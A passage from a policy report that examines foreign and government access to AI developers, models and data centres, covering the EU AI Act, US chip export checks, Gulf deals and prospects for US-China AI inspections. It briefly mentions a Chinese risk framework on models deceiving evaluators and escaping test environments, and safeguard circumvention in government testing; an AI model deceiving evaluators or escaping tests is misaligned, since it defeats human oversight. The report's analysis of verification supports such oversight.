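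These arrangements involve very little foreign access. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American. Apollo started in London, but it is a private organisation, and its contract gives the British government no right to Apollo's findings. The announced access also covers offices, documents and models, but not visits to data centres.

### The UK institute's access to models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the clearest case of a foreign state getting access to American AI systems. In its answers to a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the British institute, its American counterpart and private laboratories. Outside assessors received early versions of OpenAI's o3 model and the versions it was considering for release.

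Early access lets testers report a problem while the company can still fix it. In 2025, the British institute also examined safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI were still developing, and found ways around them. Specialists with access to government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks did this work for the companies for free. The institute could do nearly all of it from London.

No British law obliges an American company to hand over a model for testing. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Later that year, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025, the British government signed memorandums of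 understanding with both companies, but neither is legally binding.

The companies therefore decide which version the institute receives, how long it has and whether the safeguards are switched off. They have kept cooperating because they benefit from it, and a company that suddenly stopped would attract unwelcome attention. A company could still choose to stop, so the institute doesn't have guaranteed access even to the models. It also has no known right to enter the American data centres where they are trained.

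### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives a foreign authority much firmer rights. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before the rules took effect, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

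The act's strictest duties apply to models classed as a risk to society as a whole. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. A training run of that size would take about three days at a site with 100,000 H100 chips, under the assumptions used earlier for the MIRI draft.

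The Commission can investigate in several steps:

1. It asks the company for documents and information, and may first hold a structured discussion with it.
2. If the information isn't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can then demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and it can ask for source code.
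4. If it finds a problem, it can require the company to fix it, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the EU market.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act don't include entry to premises. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU's earlier Digital Services Act lets the Commission enter the premises of the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act gives the Commission access to models and code instead.

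The Commission might still be able to enter a building in Europe by using product-safety powers. As adopted in 2024, the act gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Under EU product law, those powers can include entering business premises. It is unclear how far they would extend to a data centre where the company trained the underlying model, and the Commission is not known to have tried to use them that way.

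If the training site is in Texas, the European Commission has to act through the company's sales in the EU. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU to keep its technical documents and answer the Commission. The Commission can fine the company or remove its model from the EU market without American permission, but would need it to send officials into the data centre.

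This resembles the way American regulators got access to Chinese audit papers. A company can refuse, but it may then lose a valuable market. That threat would be weaker against a laboratory that had few European customers or kept its best model for internal use. The act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. Those exemptions leave out some of the training that an arms control agreement would most need to cover.

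The European Commission's right to examine a model still comes closest to guaranteeing foreign access at an American AI company. The company can't lawfully refuse a valid request while it sells the model in Europe. But inspectors who receive a model over a network can't tell what else the company's chips are computing.

### American end-use checks

Export controls give American officials a reason to enter data centres in other countries. The US government requires licences to export many advanced AI chips, and it can carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm where controlled goods are and how their owners are using them.

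The Commerce Department can choose a transaction to check, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It usually sends an export control officer from an American embassy. The officer visits the buyer, confirms that the business exists, looks for the goods and compares their serial numbers with the export records. At a data centre, a check could establish that the declared chips were there that day, but not who was using them remotely.

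The United States can punish an exporter under its own law, but that law can't authorise American officials to enter a building in China. Under terms the two governments agreed in 2004, American officials request each end-use visit through China's commerce ministry, whose officials accompany them. China can still delay or refuse a visit.

China largely stopped scheduling checks during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2022, the Commerce Department announced a timetable for responding to governments that prevented checks. If the department couldn't complete a check within 60 days of requesting it, it would begin adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes it harder to export American goods to that buyer. If the foreign government continued to block the check for another 60 days, the department could move the buyer to the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence and often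 amounts to a ban.

Checks resumed, and that December the department removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them with the Chinese government's cooperation. As with the audit inspections, the host could avoid a penalty by letting inspectors in before a set date. The checks covered buyers of American goods in general, and none is publicly known to have taken place at a site training a frontier model.

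End-use checks are weakest against smuggling. An officer can visit the address on an export form, but smuggled chips have usually gone to a different one. The officer can find out that the chips are missing, but investigators then have to trace them through sales records and informants.

### The approved data centre programme

The Commerce Department tried to make access to data centres a condition of sale. Since 2007, it had allowed some trusted foreign buyers, called validated end users, to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2024, it extended this programme to data centres, except those in China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

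An operator had to describe its security, computer network and customers, and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. If it refused a review, it could lose the right to receive further chips under the programme. On paper, this review requirement was the clearest promise of physical access to an AI data centre in any of these arrangements. The US government could also seek assurances from the host government about how the site would use and protect the chips.

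But an operator can't bind its own government, as the United States had already discovered in China. In 2008, GAO examined the original programme, under which Chinese semiconductor plants had agreed to on-site reviews. It found that the American and Chinese governments had no specific agreement on those reviews, so the Commerce Department might not be able to carry them out. The two governments settled on procedures the following year. For the data centres, the host government's assurances would therefore have mattered at least as much as the operator's signature. The host government would have needed to promise that American inspectors could enter the country and the building, because a general promise about security wouldn't have been enough.

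No data centre is publicly known to have won approval or had an on-site review under the 2024 terms of the data centre programme. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule replaced the programme with two new kinds of approval, as part of a worldwide licensing system. In May, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce that rule.

Even an operator that won approval could have lost it. In 2025, the United States withdrew validated status from the Chinese chip plants of two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. A promise of on-site review that depends on such a status can lapse when export policy changes.

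### Microsoft, G42 and the Emirates

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. American officials had worried that G42's links to China could expose American technology. The two companies signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which covered security, responsible use of AI and compliance with export rules.

Despite its title, the agreement was between two companies, which had consulted both governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. That is a serious remedy for Microsoft, but it doesn't give American officials the right to enter the building. The companies have not published the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether it lets Microsoft's auditors inspect every hall.

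The governments became more directly involved in May 2025, when they announced a plan for an AI campus during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The campus would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about 25 times as much power as 1,400 racks of the kind Microsoft uses. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of the computing. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements.

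The public summaries of these deals mention no right of entry for American officials. The United States may not need one at halls run by American companies, because it can order those companies to produce records at home. It would have less control over a hall that G42 ran for itself, where it would have to rely on the Emirates' wish to keep receiving chips. That wish should remain strong while the campus is growing. France lost this kind of leverage in Wuhan once it had delivered the laboratory, but a chip supplier keeps its leverage for longer because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

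### The chip rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department changed its approach again on 19 November 2026. Its new rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. This appears to have also ended the approved data centre programme, because the Diffusion Rule had taken over the programme's terms.

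Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could previously rent American chips in Malaysia, for example, without importing any.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them.

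The control also applies to chips after their first sale. A data centre that at first served only local customers would come under it if the operator later rented enough capacity to a Chinese company. Sites that already rent out that much capacity to a Chinese company have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for many sales to companies headquartered in the United States.

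The rule therefore makes operators and exporters responsible for much of the checking, since they have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. The 2024 programme relied partly on site visits, but a visit would be a poor way to enforce this rule. An officer who sees 760 chips in a hall can't tell that a subsidiary in Singapore is renting them for a parent company in Beijing. To find that out, the department needs contracts, payment records and network logs.

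A licence requirement doesn't by itself entitle officials to enter a foreign building. The Commerce Department could ask for a visit before granting a licence and refuse the licence if the operator said no. It would need staff for these visits, but in 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

The rule may slightly help foreign evaluators in the United States. It removes the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting some model weights. That control might have required a British tester to get a licence to examine the weights, because American export law also covers showing technology to foreigners. Other controls may still apply, and the company would have to agree to give access.

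### How close any of this comes to guaranteed access

The table compares what each arrangement lets outsiders reach and whether the host can refuse them.

| Arrangement | Access to the company | Access to the model | Entry to the chip building | Can the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None announced | Anthropic can decline to renew the agreement |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Limited | Selected models | None announced | OpenAI approves staff and access |
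| UK AI Security Institute | By invitation | Yes, voluntarily | None known | Yes |
| European Commission | Documents and code | Yes, by law | Not under its powers over models | Only by breaking EU law |
| US end-use checks in China | Visits to buyers | No | Possible, with China's permission | Yes, at a cost to the buyer |
| US approved data centres, 2024 | Records and reviews | No | Yes, on paper | The operator could lose its approval; the host state could still block entry |
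| Gulf agreements | Reporting | No | No public right for officials | Terms largely unpublished |

The most informative access is also the easiest to withdraw. METR's researchers may learn more about Anthropic in a month than a Commerce Department officer could by walking through its data centres. But the researchers have less legal protection than the Americans at Votkinsk, who had a treaty right to stay.

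The Commission, by contrast, has a legal right of access and can impose a penalty that a large company would take seriously, but its officials would examine the model from outside. If the Commission suspected that a company had trained a second model without declaring it, access to the first model wouldn't show whether the second existed. The Commission would need records of the company's computing, which the company itself would supply.

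The United States can currently demand visits to chips abroad because other countries want chips designed by American companies, but no foreign government has a known right to visit chips in the United States. Taiwan makes most of these chips and South Korea makes much of their memory, so both could in theory ask for end-use visits to American data centres in return. Neither is likely to try, because both depend on the United States for their defence.

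## Would the United States and China admit each other's AI inspectors?

Neither government has agreed to admit the other's AI inspectors, and there is no public sign that either has asked. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Under both commitments, each side learns only what the other chooses to report.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue had been established. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Bessent had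 also proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, with another meeting by November and a communication channel for incidents. China announced the same commitments a day later but called the talks an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions inspection, verification or visits to data centres. Trump opposed sharing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

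VOA (2026) reported that the US-China AI incident channel was still not operating in mid-November and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other.

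On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to discussing verification, but comparing test methods doesn't let either side check the other's models.

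Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no agreed safety mechanism.

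The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. His opposition to global rules therefore leaves room for a bilateral agreement, though he has ruled out regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

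On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Inspectors would therefore have no agreed wording to check compliance against. Visits to training sites wouldn't verify the promise anyway, because it concerns how armed forces use models after training.

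### What experts have proposed

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two of its participants published proposals to keep an AI accident from starting a war. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

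Despite its title, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes no inspection body among these proposals, and it reports that neither government has endorsed them. Jiang's point about definitions would matter to inspectors too. At Votkinsk, both sides could agree on the length of a missile stage, but if Washington and Beijing mean different things by "human control", inspectors can't establish whether either has kept its promise.

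The hotline proposal has a practical weakness. The two armed forces already have a hotline, and Chinese officials didn't answer American calls on it after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which may take days. A data-centre manager would probably wait for approval too if inspectors arrived at short notice, so Chinese leaders would have to approve the procedure in advance.

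Experts also disagree about what the official talks should achieve. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat talks on reducing risk like an arms control negotiation. Mainly McGuire's version would need inspectors, because a warning system sets no limits for them to check. A Fudan University commentary is closer to the Brookings position, putting more weight on a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue than on quick breakthroughs.

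Proposals for an international body have come from the American side. According to Digital Today, Chris Lehane of OpenAI in May cited the IAEA as an example for a network that would link the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre with other countries' AI safety agencies, possibly including China's. Such a network could compare tests without sending anyone into a data centre. The MIRI draft agreement goes much further and would give inspectors access to the chips.

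In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for global cooperation and embedded evaluators. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the essay also proposed blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. Zhao did not mention any role for foreign inspectors in the essay. He expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as safety. When Reuters asked about the essay, China's foreign ministry criticised "threat narratives" and did not take a position on any specific way to slow development.

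### The case for refusing and the case for accepting

Neither government has published its reasons for or against admitting inspectors. Their statements on related subjects suggest five reasons to refuse:

1. The leading country would reveal more secrets than it learned.
2. The inspectors would be spies.
3. Private companies own the sites, and a government can't simply open them.
4. The other side could do forbidden work at a hidden site.
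5. A limit on training could keep China permanently behind the United States.

The argument for accepting has three premises:

1. Each country would suffer if the other lost control of a powerful model.
2. Satellites and spies alone can't establish that no dangerous training run is under way.
3. Each country would rather accept a limit than keep racing, provided it could check that the other was obeying.

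If all three are true, both countries could gain from inspection, as long as the gain outweighed the cost in secrets.

### Secrets and spies

American companies would probably lose more than Chinese ones if inspectors could read code and training records. They also keep the weights of their best models secret, while several leading Chinese companies publish theirs, so a spy would have less to steal from those Chinese companies.

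China may have more to lose than the United States from a chip count. The chips in a Chinese data centre would show how well American export controls were working. Inspectors might find smuggled Nvidia chips or learn how many usable chips Chinese factories can make. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while it built up its own supply, and that he thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. American officials could use a count to test that view and adjust the controls. Whether the leader loses more from inspections therefore depends on what inspectors are allowed to examine.

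In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories exchanged visits and worked together on protecting nuclear material. Suspicions of spying helped to end the programme after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The accusation covered far more than the laboratory visits, but it made them hard to defend in Washington.

Keeping inspectors out wouldn't stop all copying. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which China called groundless. This practice, called distillation, needs only an internet connection. Admitting inspectors would, however, add the risk of physical tampering. A host could reduce that risk by having its own staff handle the instruments, as Norway did in its exercise with Britain.

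The two countries distrust each other's products as well as each other's people. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS describes American restrictions on imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters, and reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database identified what it called a backdoor in it. A government with such suspicions is unlikely to connect the other side's sensor to its servers unless its own engineers helped design and test the sensor.

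### Companies and their governments

Congress could pass a law requiring American AI companies to admit inspectors, so private ownership is mainly a political obstacle. The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. Before the September talks, it suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks, according to Reuters.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Some Democrats want much stricter AI rules, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. But the President can veto a law, and a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so neither party could open AI training sites to foreign inspectors if the other were united against it.

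Chinese companies are already more exposed to their own government. Zhao explains that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The rules don't give independent evaluators a permanent place inside a company, and they may not cover models that a company never offers to the public. Beijing could probably order a company to admit foreign inspectors, but it hasn't given them a right to enter.

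### Hidden sites

Visits to declared sites can't rule out a secret one, but they can reduce the number of chips a government has to worry about. Suppose American intelligence estimated that China had 2 million advanced chips, give or take 10 per cent, and inspectors counted 1.7 million at declared sites. Between 100,000 and 500,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Even 100,000 would be more than enough for a training run that the MIRI draft would ban.

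American officials can estimate China's chip imports from sales and smuggling investigations, but they know less about chips made in China. The uncertainty will grow as China makes more of its own chips, so a count of China's chips would be more useful if it began early.

China would face a different problem because American companies run data centres in many countries, and Washington can't consent to an inspection in the Emirates or Malaysia. An agreement covering only American territory would leave out some of the chips that worried Beijing.

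### Would both countries prefer a verified limit?

The two countries increasingly describe the same dangers. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has issued a non-binding framework that covers the risks of models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and escaping from test environments. American developers worry about the same things. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits the survival of its dialogue with Tsinghua to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Inspection doesn't require trust either, since a government that trusted the other wouldn't need inspectors.

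Persuading the two governments to want a limit may be harder than persuading them to admit inspectors to verify it. Suppose the largest American training run had used 10²⁷ operations and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations per training run would stop China from matching a model that American companies could continue to use. A ceiling of 10²⁸ would eventually stop the American companies and let China catch up. Beijing has reason to reject the lower ceiling and Washington the higher one, even if inspectors could enforce either perfectly.

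Official statements suggest that both governments still put the AI race first. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argued that America's best defence was to keep its laboratories at the frontier. China argues that AI safety shouldn't become a pretext for technological barriers. The weakest premise in the case for inspection is therefore that each government would rather accept a verified limit than keep racing, although a serious accident could change both governments' views.

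The United States could also try to gain access through economic threats or incentives. Its threat to ban trading in Chinese shares opened Chinese audit firms to American inspectors, and it could offer better AI chips in return for visits to data centres. But China's few orders for H200s suggest that this offer is losing value. The new American chip rule, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, gave Beijing another grievance. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen after allegations that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. She added that Beijing could see officials in Washington fighting among themselves and didn't know whom to talk to.

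### Four possible first steps

The two governments could start with something smaller than a general right of inspection. The table compares four proposals. Bessent has said he expects the two governments to exchange testing methods, but neither has publicly committed to any of the other three proposals.

| First step | What the host reveals | What the other side could establish | Main difficulty |
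|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging testing methods | How it looks for dangerous abilities | Whether both sides' tests give similar results | A test can contain dangerous knowledge |
| Reciprocal visits to one declared data centre | The building and the number and type of chips | That those chips were there on the day | The host chooses a site it is happy to show |
| Inspectors from third countries | The same facts, with less direct exposure to its rival | The same facts, from a more neutral witness | Finding countries that both sides trust |
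| A shared facility for checking computations | Its records and models, to sealed machines | Whether the logged training took place and the model passes agreed tests | Security, and training that the host never logged |

Exchanging testing methods would reveal the least. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts that extract dangerous information. They could also test the same published model separately and compare results, which would expose no secret weights. The comparison would show whether their tests agreed, but not what models either country had trained. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, proposes going a little further, with a working group to discuss how each side uses tests to decide when to slow development.

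China's participant might be the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) says was created to take part in international discussions of AI governance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that neither government has an institution with both technical skill in testing models and authority over national security and diplomacy. The experts who understood the tests might therefore have no power to commit their governments.

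Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reports that American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, including US national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The Chinese side raised the idea, and the Americans are open to discussing nuclear test sites too. The two governments have no agreement, but these talks are the best evidence that they can at least consider letting each other's officials into sensitive buildings.

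AI inspections would be easiest to begin at a government-owned computing centre, because no company would have to consent. Inspectors could practise counting chips and find out how long it takes. They would learn little about the rest of the country, since a site with 20,000 chips would hold only 1 per cent of a national stock of 2 million.

Inspectors from third countries would make direct spying harder, and the United States and China have used them before. Under the 1953 Korean armistice, the American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. Teams from these four countries watched ports on both sides for forbidden weapons. The two pairs of countries often disagreed, and the UN Command ended the inspections in the South in 1956 after accusing the other side of breaking the armistice and obstructing the teams in the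 North.

Finding neutral countries for AI inspections would also be difficult. In November 2026, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. Beijing might therefore reject inspectors from most of the countries with relevant expertise. Each side could nominate countries of its choice, as in Korea, but the inspectors would then need a way to settle disagreements.

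A shared facility could establish the most about a declared training run while revealing the least to human inspectors, but it would take the longest to build. Engineers from both countries could practice with published models first, so that a security failure would expose nothing valuable. The two governments would still need chip counts and some way to look for hidden sites.
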